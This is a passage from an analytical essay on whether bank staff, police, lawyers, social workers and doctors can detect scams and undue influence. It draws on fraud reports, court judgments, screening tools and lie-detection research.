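In a confidence trick, fraudsters win the target's trust and then use it to take the target's money. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Goffman (1952) described how American teams did this. One member found the target, whom criminals call the mark, and won his trust. Another let him bet on a game he thought the team had rigged in his favour. He won a little, then staked far more and lost it all through an apparent accident. He could hardly complain without admitting he had meant to cheat.

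Some marks complained anyway, so one of the team might stay behind to console the mark and help him accept his loss. Goffman thought that the mark, besides losing money, could no longer believe he was shrewd and had to see himself as an easy victim. Goffman was writing about people who had already paid, but a similar reluctance may explain why some targets reject a warning. A customer who accepts that her fiancé is a fraudster loses the fiancé and some of her faith in her own judgement.

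*Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) draws seven principles from scams that Wilson demonstrated on the BBC's hidden-camera programme *The Real Hustle*. Fraudsters distract people, exploit their obedience to authority, surround them with accomplices posing as fellow players, involve them in something dishonest, disguise who they are, appeal to their needs or greed, and hurry them. Stajano and Wilson wanted to explain why targets fall for scams, but several of the principles also help explain why nobody else steps in. For example, a caller who threatens arrest within the hour leaves the target little time to phone a relative for advice.

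A scammer who poses as an authority can make the target feel obliged to keep secrets. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes criminals who pose as police and ask the target to help investigate fraud at a bank branch. A customer who believes this will suspect the cashier, so the cashier's questions may only make the story more convincing.

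Accomplices can pose as bystanders. In the three-card trick, a street betting game, the people who seem to be winning often work with the dealer. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes an online equivalent, in which one fraudster runs a WhatsApp group as an investment "mentor" and others pose as members who praise the advice. A husband looking over his wife's shoulder would see a group of satisfied investors and might join it himself.

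The cover story is meant mainly for bank staff. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, told Singapore's parliament that scammers coach victims on what to say at the bank. The Philipps' fraudster had done the same in Bristol. Coached customers may be lying, but they have little reason to look guilty if they think the lie protects a police investigation.

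### Why payment gives an outsider a chance

A romance fraud may consist entirely of private messages until the first payment. The bank handling that payment has records of the customer's normal spending, so its staff can notice a change without knowing anything about the fraudster. An unusually large sum, a new recipient or a first purchase of cryptocurrency gives them a reason to ask questions.

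AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, trains bank staff to notice other signs. American Banker's *Banks get help from AARP to spot elder abuse* mentions a companion who speaks for the customer, someone seeking power of attorney over the customer's affairs, and an older person asking for large quantities of gift cards.

AARP describes a case at a bank in Columbus, Ohio. A visibly shaken woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash, saying it was to buy her husband a boat, and refused a cheque or transfer. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office, where the woman could not give any details about the boat. After 20 minutes she began to explain that someone claiming to be a sheriff had phoned and told her she would be arrested for missing jury duty unless she paid a bond by depositing the cash in a cryptocurrency machine at a shop.

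Pitts asked why the police would want that, then asked the woman to fetch her phone from her car. The caller had been waiting on hold for 40 minutes, which a real police officer would be unlikely to do. Even then, she was not completely convinced it was a scam until officers at a police station told her there was no warrant.

Many honest customers are anxious, and some sellers want cash. The weak point in the woman's story was that she knew what the money was for but nothing else about the purchase. Pitts discovered this only by asking, much as the interviewers in Levine's experiment caught liars. Pitts also had a private room, and no fraudster was listening through the customer's phone, whereas one had been in Bristol.

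A call in progress is a useful warning sign, but neither phone was visibly in use at the counter. Many scam payments don't look unusual either. UK Finance counted 6,335 romance scams in 2025, with 61,501 payments and total losses of £39.2 million, or almost ten payments per case at about £640 each. In purchase scams, where people pay for goods or services that never arrive, the average loss was £671. A scammer doesn't need to coach someone who thinks she is renting a holiday cottage on what to tell the bank, because she will say what she believes.

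Shop workers have less information than bank staff because they seldom know what a customer normally buys. Singapore police describe employees who receive an email, apparently from their boss, asking them to buy gift cards for staff or clients. They mostly buy the cards in person, at shops such as 7-Eleven, and send the codes to the fraudster. If an assistant asks what the cards are for, the customer will give an honest and reasonable answer. It would be better to ask whether the customer has spoken to the boss.

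### Does training help bank staff?

AARP's BankSafe is an online training course that takes about an hour. Employees watch videos of realistic cases, play the part of a teller and practise asking questions. In a 2018 pilot, researchers at Virginia Tech compared trained employees with a control group for six months. The pilot covered 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches in 11 states.

AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports the main results. The group sizes below are estimates, calculated by dividing each group's total by its average.

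| | Trained employees | Untrained employees |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved for customers | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Average saved per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Approximate number of employees | 1,040 | 780 |

The difference is large, but one case may explain much of it. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer in the pilot avoided losing $500,000. If a trained employee handled that case, it accounts for more than half of the trained group's total. Without it, the average falls to about $385 per trained employee, still over five times the untrained average. But the totals are so small that one or two more large cases in either group could change the comparison.

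AARP does not explain in its announcement how employees ended up in each group. If the training attracted branches that already took fraud seriously, those branches might have saved more money than the others even without it. Random assignment would have dealt with this problem.

Trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected cases as untrained employees. As with the extra arrests for coercive control, this could reflect better recognition or just a greater willingness to report, and AARP did not say in its announcement how many of the reports were correct. Trained employees' scores on a knowledge test rose by 133%, against 33% for the others, but people who know the warning signs may still miss them at a busy counter.

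The course includes a game in which employees see a series of situations and decide which might be abuse. If AARP published how often employees flagged the harmless situations, readers would have a false alarm rate as well as a hit rate, at least for written or filmed cases.

The pilot is weaker evidence about telephone scams by strangers than its headline figures suggest, because a family member was responsible in 70% of the cases that employees halted, according to AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds*. A teller can see a nephew who stands beside his aunt and answers for her, although a court might later have to decide whether he used undue influence. It is much harder for the teller to notice a fraudster who is waiting on a phone the customer left in the car.

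### Calling the police to the branch

In the UK, branch staff who suspect a customer is the target of a fraud can make an emergency call to the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police. The roofers had followed the customers in a van and were waiting outside, where officers arrested them on suspicion of fraud. The customers said the company had cold-called them and been very pushy, and they had no contract.

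The early figures below come from FF News' *Banking Protocol Prevents £25M in Fraud and Leads to 197 Arrests*, and the later ones from UK Finance. The averages and arrest rates for 2025 and for the whole scheme are calculated from those totals.

| | Early figures | 2025 | Launch to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3,682 | 12,034 | more than 81,000 |
| Money protected | £24.7 million | £58.8 million | £433 million |
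| Average per call | £6,720 | about £4,900 | about £5,300 |
| Arrests | 197 | 136 | 1,662 |
| Arrests per 100 calls | 5.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Bank staff sometimes recognise a scam in time, and thousands of customers a year may keep their money as a result. But the figures don't include frauds that passed through branches unnoticed, so they can't show what share of scams staff recognise. They also don't show how many of the calls to police were false alarms about customers making unusual but legitimate purchases.

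People in the UK lost £576.4 million in 2025 through payments that fraudsters tricked them into authorising. Comparing the £58.8 million with that total would be unfair to branch staff, because many of those people paid through a website or app with no cashier present. The total also excludes frauds that staff prevented altogether, because UK Finance leaves failed attempts out of its count of confirmed cases.

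The fall in arrests is also hard to interpret. Staff may now call the police on weaker evidence, or more of the fraudsters may be abroad, with nobody nearby to arrest. A call can be correct without leading to an arrest, as a call in Columbus would have been.

Money counted as "protected" can later be lost, because a customer who still believes the fraudster can go home and pay another way. Banks have told the British regulator that the scheme does not always work when the police fail to change the customer's mind.

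AARP says about half of exploitation cases are caught because someone happened to see or hear something before the money left the account. This figure covers only the cases people stop, so it doesn't show how many they miss. Surveys of victims could help by asking whether anyone questioned the payment and what happened next. They would include frauds that succeeded, but would still leave out people who are too ashamed to report a scam or have not yet realised they are in one.

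### Missed signs in romance fraud

In *Combating romance fraud* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how six British banks and payment firms handled this type of fraud. The review covered 60 confirmed cases, with losses ranging from £100 to £428,249.

In 42% of the cases, customers gave the firm misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence. Some said they had met the fraudster in person, and one supplied fabricated documents. Fraudsters also tended to start with small requests, which helped them gain the customer's trust. These early payments also helped later ones avoid detection, because firms were less likely to flag payments to a recipient they already treated as trusted.

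Staff also missed frauds that customers had barely hidden. One customer wanted to send cryptocurrency to Iraq and explained that a "partner" in the military could accept nothing else. Staff approved the payment despite screenshots of the conversations, and failed to identify the fraud in four separate interventions. Another customer made 15 international payments totalling £190,000 at a branch, supposedly to buy property. Staff did not ask for documents or question why the money was going to several accounts in different names.

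Automatic systems had similar gaps. One customer made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000 before the firm recognised the activity as out of character. In another case, a system detected five small payments to the same new recipient in one day and held the last two for staff to review.

The more successful staff helped customers test the story for themselves. They suggested searching online for other uses of the fraudster's photographs, or described similar scams and let customers make the comparison. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. Another firm relied heavily on standard chat scripts and missed opportunities in nearly all of its cases, perhaps because fraudsters can easily prepare for scripted questions.

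The FCA chose only cases in which someone had lost money, and it acknowledges that firms prevent many other frauds, so its review shows how staff miss romance fraud but not how often. The reviewers also knew that every customer was a victim. The request to send cryptocurrency to Iraq should have worried staff at the time, but people often buy property in their country of origin, and hindsight may make that explanation seem weaker than it did at the counter. The FCA did not review honest payments, so it is unclear how many customers with real partners abroad would have to be questioned for staff to find one fraud.

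### When relatives raise the alarm

Relatives may know things the bank doesn't, such as that the customer has never met her fiancé. In one of the FCA's cases, a victim's father reported the fraud and the victim's vulnerability to a local branch, which took no action. The fraud went on for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. Firms in other cases were also reluctant to act on what families told them, because the customer had not authorised these relatives to deal with the account.

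Banks have some reason to be cautious about warnings from relatives. Relatives were responsible for most of the thefts that staff stopped in the BankSafe pilot, and a son could report his mother's harmless new boyfriend to keep control of her money. But a bank can listen to a relative without revealing anything about the account or handing over control of it. The branch could have compared the father's warning with its own payment records, which he could not see. The FCA says firms may sometimes need to speak to a relative even without formal authorisation.

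Relatives who recognise a scam may still be unable to stop it. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025) told Singapore's parliament about a 64-year-old woman who met a man online. He said he was working on an oil rig and would marry her when the project was finished. Over about two years she sent him around S$400,000, supposedly for equipment and his workers' wages. Her family and the police both told her it was a scam, but she kept paying until the police had spoken to her several times.

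### Stopping a payment the target still wants to make

At the time, neither the police nor the banks in Singapore had the legal power to block her payments. The Protection from Scams Act 2025, which took effect on 1 July that year, lets police issue restriction orders to banks. An officer must have reason to believe that a person will transfer money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow money for the scammer, and must decide that the order is necessary to protect that person.

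The order blocks transfers, cash machines and credit, though the target can apply to the police for living expenses. It lasts for up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times, to a maximum of 180 days. Police are supposed to use this time to persuade the target, with help from relatives or counsellors. After that the order ends, even if the target still intends to pay.

When police decide whether to issue an order, they consider whether the person is still in contact with the suspected scammer and still believes them. Those facts help to predict another payment, but they don't prove there is a scam, because someone in a genuine relationship would behave the same way. Parents who believed in brainwashing made a similar mistake when they treated their child's loyalty to a group as proof of the group's power over the child. Police therefore need independent evidence, such as a payment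 to an account they have already linked to fraud.

In *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, the opposition politician Lim (2025) supported the bill but objected to how far it let police intrude into private transactions. He also doubted that police would always know better than the target, since even professionals fall for scams, and feared that a freeze might only delay the payment. He suggested letting people give a trusted friend or relative the power to freeze their account, or opt out of police orders in advance.

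Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, proposed an opt-out that people would have to request in person, with compulsory counselling and a 30-day wait. The wait would make it harder for a fraudster to talk a target into opting out during a scam.

Sun replied that orders were a temporary last resort, and that anyone who still paid a scammer after the maximum period would have to take responsibility. She added that relatives often have to support the victim afterwards, and sometimes the state does too. If a target agreed to let a trusted sibling monitor the account, an order might not be needed, but the police would still decide. In a public consultation, about 90% of respondents had supported the proposals.

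The time limit is a reasonable answer to the objection about autonomy, especially because the target's choice depends on false information. The woman in Sun's example thought she was helping her future husband pay his workers, and no payment to the fraudster could have done that. The time limit is a weaker answer to the worry that police might be wrong. A person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police with evidence that the other party is genuine, but the order stays in force during the appeal and the Commissioner's decision is final. A mistake can also affect other people, because orders cover joint accounts.

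Singapore has no figures yet on how often its police get these judgements right. In January 2025, Sun told parliament that the police did not keep count of their successful and unsuccessful interventions with potential victims. The police have since reported that interventions by their Anti-Scam Centre and its partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026. Like the British total, this one doesn't include the scams they failed to recognise in time.

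Sun had expected five to ten restriction orders a month. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports a total of 12 by 15 February 2026, seven and a half months after the law took effect. Police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk, nine were still in force, and two had reached the 180-day limit.

Police had issued only two orders by 21 August 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore. Those must be the two that expired, since no later order could have run for 180 days by mid-February. Police can extend an order only if they need more time to persuade the person, so they had apparently not convinced either person after five months. The ministry did not say whether those two people later sent the money.

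## Can doctors, lawyers and social workers detect undue influence?

Singapore's police try to detect scams before the victim sends money. Judges usually have to decide years later what happened in conversations that nobody else heard. English law lets them infer undue influence, whether by pressure or by abuse of trust, from the surrounding circumstances. A solicitor, social worker or doctor who meets the person earlier has a harder task, because many of those circumstances are not yet known.

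### How courts infer what nobody saw

The leading English judgment is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). It covers eight cases in which a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said he had unduly influenced her. Lord Nicholls, who wrote the main opinion, described two ways to prove such a claim.

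To prove what lawyers call actual undue influence, the wife has to show that her husband did something improper, such as threatening her. If they were alone at the time, the only evidence may be their conflicting accounts.

To prove presumed undue influence, the wife instead shows that she trusted her husband to look after her finances, or that he dominated her in some other way, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. Her husband then has to produce evidence that she acted freely. If he can't, the judge may conclude that he abused her trust.

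The law presumes influence in some relationships, such as those between solicitor and client and between doctor and patient, so only the transaction is in question. Marriage is not one of them, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large sum out of affection.

The test for the transaction comes from *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 case about a woman who had given almost all her property to a religious sisterhood. Judges ask whether the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or some other ordinary motive. Lord Nicholls pointed out that without this test, judges would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. He thought a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts would not normally call for an explanation either, since the family often lives on what the business earns.

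A court can presume undue influence without direct evidence of pressure, as in the 1881 case *Bainbrigge v Browne*. A father who was short of money persuaded his children to mortgage their future share of the family property to pay his debts. The children were still partly under his control and knew little about business, so the judge expected him to justify what he had done. He never came to court, and the children won.

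The judge relied on facts that are easier to prove years later, such as who depended on whom and who gained, rather than detecting pressure as a cashier might hope to. This approach can miss manipulation or find it where there was none. A nephew who talks his aunt out of £200 a month may never take enough at once to need an explanation. An honest friend may lose a generous gift because the only person who could confirm it has died. A court's finding of undue influence is therefore weaker ground truth than the DNA evidence that exposes a false confession.

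Wills are harder to challenge. In England and Wales the challenger has to prove coercion, and a court with only circumstantial evidence is likely to decide that the persuasion was legitimate. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) calls this too difficult, because the influence often happens in private and the person who made the will is usually dead by the time anyone objects. The commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended letting courts infer undue influence where there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The person relying on the will would then have to satisfy the court that there was none, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Modernising wills*.

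British Columbia went further in 2014. There, the burden of proof shifts once a challenger shows that someone was in a position where they could have dominated the will-maker, or where the will-maker could have become dependent on them. A daughter who nurses her mother through a long illness could easily meet this test. The Canadian rule should catch more manipulators than the English one, but it also requires more honest carers to prove that they did not use undue influence.

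### Seeing the person alone

A bank that lends against a couple's home knows little about their marriage. The House of Lords considered whether banks should have to find out if a husband had pressured his wife, and decided that this was neither desirable nor practicable. It also refused to make solicitors responsible for finding out. The Court of Appeal had wanted a solicitor who was not satisfied that the wife was free from improper influence to stop acting for her if she insisted on going ahead. Lord Nicholls said that solicitors were not equipped to investigate this and usually lacked the necessary information. He added that many wives would be outraged by the questions, and that the couple would have to pay for an inquiry that would probably be inconclusive.

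The Lords set out a procedure instead. The bank writes to the wife directly and asks her to choose a solicitor. It explains that it wants the solicitor's written confirmation so that she can't later dispute that the documents bind her. It sends the solicitor details of the loan and the husband's existing debts. If the bank suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it must tell the solicitor why.

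The solicitor then meets the wife face to face, without her husband. The solicitor explains the documents in plain language and warns her that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. They discuss what the couple could use to repay the loan if the business failed. The solicitor tells her that the decision is hers alone, asks whether she wants to go ahead, and offers to negotiate with the bank, for example to lower the limit on what she could owe. The solicitor sends the bank its confirmation only with the wife's permission.

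Such a meeting can correct false information. For example, a wife whose husband has told her that she is guaranteeing £20,000 will learn that the true figure is £200,000. The meeting also gives her a chance to say privately that she doesn't want to sign. The solicitor may notice that she is surprised by the size of the debts or has never seen the business accounts.

Pressure is harder to remove, because the wife has to go home to her husband afterwards. She may sign because she fears that refusing would be worse, or because she trusts him and still believes, after listening carefully to every warning, that he would never risk the house. Lord Nicholls accepted that someone can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under another person's influence. Lord Bingham expected the procedure to virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to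 reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

The solicitor may also work for the husband. The Lords allowed this because it saves money and because some wives would rather talk to a family solicitor than to a stranger. A solicitor who knows the couple may notice sooner that something is wrong, but a wife may say less to someone her husband also employs. Some meetings are also only a formality. Lawyers for the wives called the existing system a charade, and Lord Nicholls found the poor quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases.

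The procedure's main strength is that it applies whenever one partner offers to guarantee the other's debts, whether or not anyone is suspicious. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) extended it to loans that are only partly for one partner's benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she met a Mr Bishop. She owned her home outright and had substantial savings, and he persuaded her to exchange both for a property he was building. In 2013 they remortgaged it for £384,000. The bank knew that £39,500 of this, about 10%, would pay off his car loan and credit card.

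A county court judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her, but three courts in turn treated the remortgage as ordinary joint borrowing, for which the bank did not need to follow the procedure. The Supreme Court held instead that the procedure applies if more than a trivial part of a loan pays one partner's debts, and that the lender should not judge the level of risk in a particular case. The rule will send many couples to a solicitor when there is no undue influence between them, but a false alarm means a short meeting rather than a frozen account.

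A meeting with a solicitor might not have helped Waller-Edwards. The bank thought the loan would also help the couple buy a property to let, but Bishop used some of it to pay his former wife as part of their divorce. A solicitor working from the bank's information would have explained the wrong plan. But if Waller-Edwards had never heard of the property to let, that explanation could have exposed the lie.

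### A checklist for social workers

Social workers can visit the person at home, speak to neighbours and ask to see bank records. In California, social workers at Adult Protective Services investigate the abuse of older and dependent adults. Since 2014 the state has defined undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority and tactics, and the fairness of the result, but an unfair result alone is not enough to prove undue influence.

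The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues, 2016) is a form based on this definition. Under each of the four headings, the social worker ticks whatever applies and writes down examples. The form has no score or pass mark. It ends with possible next steps, such as a medical evaluation, interviews with friends and family, or a call to the client's bank.

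In *Screening for Undue Influence* (2016), Mary Joy Quinn, a retired director of San Francisco's probate court, describes using the case of a woman called Mrs D to teach the form. Mrs D was a 93-year-old millionaire with few friends. Two younger men she knew through business borrowed money from her and did not repay it. Two "friends" then moved into one of her homes and confined her to a room behind the garage. They told callers that she was asleep, and told her that drug dealers were outside and that her family had abandoned her.

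The table sets her case beside an invented one, in which a daughter honestly cares for her widowed mother.

| Heading on the form | Mrs D | The widowed mother |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | In declining health and isolated | Frail, grieving and dependent on her daughter |
| Influencer's power | The men have access to her home and money | The daughter has power of attorney |
| Tactics | The men turn visitors away and frighten her | The daughter moves in |
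| Outcome | Unpaid loans and loss of freedom | A new will that favours the daughter |

A social worker could tick a box under all four headings in both cases. The written examples would easily distinguish the two cases, but only if the social worker knew what to write. In Mrs D's case, a niece discovered what was happening when she visited.

Talking to Mrs D might not have been enough. While the authorities investigated, the men coached her for tests of her mental state. Then they travelled with her to Reno, where one of them married her. The official who conducted the wedding testified that she understood what she was doing. She may have, but a person can understand a marriage without choosing it freely. Lord Nicholls made the same point about wives and mortgages.

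The form draws on existing research and the advice of practitioners. *Developing an undue influence screening tool for Adult Protective Services* (2017) describes four focus groups with 33 staff and interviews with four experts on elder abuse and two administrators. In the field test, according to Quinn, 11 social workers filled in a draft for 15 cases.

That is enough to find out whether social workers can use the form, but not whether their conclusions are right, because nobody had independently established which of the 15 clients were victims. Some of the experts were enthusiastic, and one wished they had had the form 20 years earlier. Others worried that social workers would misunderstand the terms or judge the same situation differently from one another. Quinn and colleagues left testing the form's reliability and validity to later research.

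Four years later, *Susceptibility to Undue Influence* (Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues, 2021) still found no study that had tested this checklist or any other formal tool for assessing undue influence. California was nevertheless teaching social workers to use the checklist in 2023 (Academy for Professional Excellence, *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual*). That is reasonable if the checklist only reminds them what to ask and record. Using a completed checklist to justify taking control of someone's money would be much harder to defend.

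Researchers have tested some screening tools for related problems, with mixed results. *Measuring Utility of VASS Elder Mistreatment Screener* (Tuseth, Dong and Bergren, 2021) compared a ten-question screener with a detailed questionnaire among 3,157 older Chinese adults in the United States. The questionnaire identified 637 people who reported mistreatment, and the screener missed 365 of them, a hit rate of 43%. The published counts imply a false alarm rate of about 8%, and only 57% of those who screened positive had reported mistreatment on the longer questionnaire. Both tools relied on what the older adults said about themselves, so someone who trusted a manipulator completely could have gone undetected by both.

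*A Short Screening Measure of Contextual Vulnerability for Financial Exploitation* (Campbell and Lichtenberg, 2020) describes a more promising 17-item scale, covering the financial, social and psychological setting in which an older person makes a decision. The scale distinguishes people who have been financially exploited from people who have not. However, some participants were seeking financial coaching after a scam or theft. Losing the money may itself have made them anxious or isolated, so the scale might work less well during a scam.

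### What a doctor can add

Lawyers often ask doctors for an opinion when relatives dispute a will. The doctor may have treated the person who made it, or may know them only from medical records after their death. Herrmann and colleagues, two psychiatrists and two lawyers, argue that doctors should mostly confine themselves to how susceptible the person was. Doctors know how to assess memory loss, depression and physical dependence, which can each make it harder to resist pressure, but it is up to the court to decide whether anyone applied that pressure.

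Susceptibility doesn't prove manipulation, because a susceptible person may never meet a manipulator. Healthy people can also be manipulated. The Philipps, for example, lost £700,000 without any suggestion that they lacked mental capacity. A doctor who finds no dementia or depression in a patient has therefore ruled out some sources of vulnerability, but not manipulation.

Specialists disagree about how much further doctors should go. An international task force of experts on mental health in old age suggested that undue influence becomes more likely as the number of red flags rises. Lists of these flags include being over 75, being widowed, living alone, having a live-in carer and making changes to a will. Others object that changes to a will are outside a doctor's expertise. *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016) describes the published advice to clinicians as conflicting.

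Counting red flags is risky because many blameless families have several. According to Herrmann and colleagues, nobody has studied how common the flags are in genuine cases, or which are necessary or sufficient. They cite a Canadian survey of more than 2,000 older people in which 0.4% reported that someone had tried to influence them to change their will. If that figure is right, and a doctor screened everyone with the 80% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate of the cautious observer described earlier, only about 3% of the doctor's alarms would be correct. The proportion would be much higher among patients whose relatives were already worried, and the survey must have missed people who did not realise what was happening.

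Medical records sometimes contain better evidence than a list of risk factors. For example, a hospital nurse may have written down that a visitor told a patient to change her will or find somewhere else to live. That note records the pressure itself, and hindsight could not have shaped it because the nurse wrote it before anyone knew about the dispute.

### Patients who ask for help to die

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which proposed to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales, would have required doctors to look for pressure routinely. An earlier version ran out of time after members of the House of Lords tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). The Labour MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced the bill on 17 June 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*).

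MPs rejected the new bill on 11 September by 286 votes to 270, so assisted dying remains illegal in England and Wales as of December 2026. Another MP could bring a similar bill the following year but would have to start from the beginning, according to Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*. In *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt* (2026), the law professor Alexandra Mullock writes that she expects the argument to continue.

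The bill would have applied to adults with mental capacity who had less than six months to live. Patients would have needed a "clear, settled and informed wish" to die, reached without coercion or pressure (Nugent, 2026, *UK End of Life Bill*). Two doctors would have assessed each request separately, at least seven days apart. If both approved it, a review panel would have examined the case, and the patient would then normally have waited another 14 days.

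These checks have some of the same strengths and weaknesses as the solicitor's meeting. A doctor can make sure the patient understands the illness and the alternatives, and can ask in private whether anyone has been pressing for a decision. A wavering patient has several chances to stop. But a patient who is afraid of a relative, or has come to share the relative's view that dying would be best for everyone, could give the same answers to both doctors and the panel.

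Coercion was one of the concerns that Catholic bishops raised about the bill, according to The Catholic Herald's *House of Commons rejects assisted suicide Bill*. Opponents of assisted dying commonly argue that pressure may be no more than sighs about the cost of care, which a doctor is unlikely to discover. Supporters answer that a system with several checks is safer than one in which people end their lives in secret and nobody asks about pressure beforehand. They also point to places where assisted dying is legal and the authorities have found few cases of coercion. They say relatives there more often try to talk a patient out of an assisted death than into one.

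A low number of detected cases is weak evidence that coercion is rare, because doctors who can't recognise coercion will report very little of it. A count of no false confessions was weak evidence for the same reason. Doctors are also more likely to hear about some kinds of pressure than others. A son who opposes his mother's decision to have an assisted death has good reason to phone her doctor, while one who wants her house would want to keep quiet. Doctors could therefore see more pressure against assisted dying even if pressure in favour of it were just as common. But this doesn't show that hidden coercion is common, and opponents of assisted dying can't use the lack of detected cases to work out how common it is.

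Patients' stated reasons are also ambiguous. In Oregon, which has allowed assisted dying since 1997, doctors report that for close to half of the patients who die under the law, their concerns included being a burden on family, friends or carers. Some may say this because a relative has made them feel like a burden. Others may have valued their independence all their lives and ask to die for that reason. A doctor would need to know the patient and the family well to tell the difference, and even then might not be sure.

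A doctor who overlooks coercion may help to end the life of someone who did not freely choose to die, while one who wrongly suspects it may deny a dying person something they want very much. Nugent, who supports the bill, writes that his wife's quality of life soared once she had made plans to end her life if she needed to, although she eventually died naturally.

A wrongful refusal of assisted dying is more likely to come to light than a wrongful approval, because the refused patient can complain, ask for another opinion or tell a journalist. After a wrongful approval, the patient will be dead, and the person who knows most about the pressure may be the one who applied it. Mrs Philipp could tell her bank within weeks that a fraudster had deceived her, but researchers who study assisted dying can't ask patients afterwards whether they were pressured.

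## What improves observers' judgement, and do they act on what they notice?

Most experiments on improving observers' judgement study lie detection. Their results apply only partly to manipulation, because a manipulator can use true statements, and a target who repeats a false story may believe it. But many scams depend on a lie, and an observer who exposes it has a good chance of exposing the manipulation too.

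The table compares the main aids. Levine (2018) cites the figure for training in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*. The figures for group discussion come from Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015), and the others from Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015). All the figures come from separate experiments with different speakers, so small differences between rows mean little.

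| Aid | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the signs of lying | 54% | 58% |
| Discussion in groups of three | 54% | 60% to 62% |
| Familiarity with the subject | near 50% | 69% |
| Facts about the situation | about 55% | up to 75% |
| Expert questioning | about 55% | up to 77% |
| Questioning that holds back evidence | about 55% | 85% |

### Learning the signs of lying

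*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 experiments that compared trained and untrained people. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. It helped people recognise lies (0.42) but made almost no difference to recognising truths (0.06). Courses about what liars say worked better than courses about body language or tone of voice.

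Levine suspects that training mostly makes people more cynical. He cites figures in which trained people recognised 55% of lies, up from 49%, but only 56% of truths, down from 58%. They were more suspicious, but also slightly better at telling lies from truths, since hits rose by six percentage points and false alarms by only two. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of that ability, rose only from about 0.18 to 0.28, far below the 2.1 of the cautious observer described earlier.

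Some of this small gain may not come from what the course teaches. In 2005, Levine and colleagues trained some people in real signs of lying and gave others a placebo course on useless ones. In the first experiment, the people with the real training did worst. The researchers checked the test recordings and found that three of the four "real" signs were more common in the truthful statements. They then designed a course around the signs that did appear in the recordings. People who took it were right 58% of the time, compared with 56% after a placebo course and 50% with no training. Both kinds of course made people more likely to call a statement a lie.

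Checklists for analysing a statement's content have a similar weakness. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) discusses one that some courts accept. A threshold that catches 95% of lies also rejects 75% of true statements, while one that rejects only 1% of true statements catches fewer than 9% of lies.

Knowing which verbal signs are valid doesn't seem to help much either. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people about 17 possible signs and then had them judge eight statements. People who knew more about the signs found true statements slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but were no better at recognising lies. Whether they watched a video, listened to the audio or read a transcript made no significant difference.

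Training may be more useful when it teaches people what to ask and what evidence to collect, as BankSafe and the police course on coercive control tried to do.

### Why facts help more than faces

In 2010, J. Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw reported ten studies in which some observers received facts about the situation. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) quotes their explanation that, in all but one study, only this information varied. The speakers' behaviour in those studies was the same for everyone, so more revealing faces can't explain why the better-informed observers did better.

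Suppose a woman tells a cashier that she is sending £9,000 to a builder for a new roof. The cashier can study her expression, but many honest customers look nervous about spending that much. A neighbour who knows she rents a ground-floor flat would doubt the story however calmly she told it.

*Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) distinguishes counting the details in a story from asking whether they make sense. Someone can invent any number of details, but each has to fit what the listener knows. A person's manner is a poor guide to honesty because some honest people habitually seem dishonest. Levine gives himself as an example because he has no visual memory and so can't honestly describe what an event looked like.

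A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose half of the speakers are lying, and liars and honest people differ on some sign by *d* standard deviations. If both groups follow normal curves of equal width, an observer does best by drawing a line halfway between the two averages. The share of correct judgements is then:

best accuracy = Φ(*d* ÷ 2)

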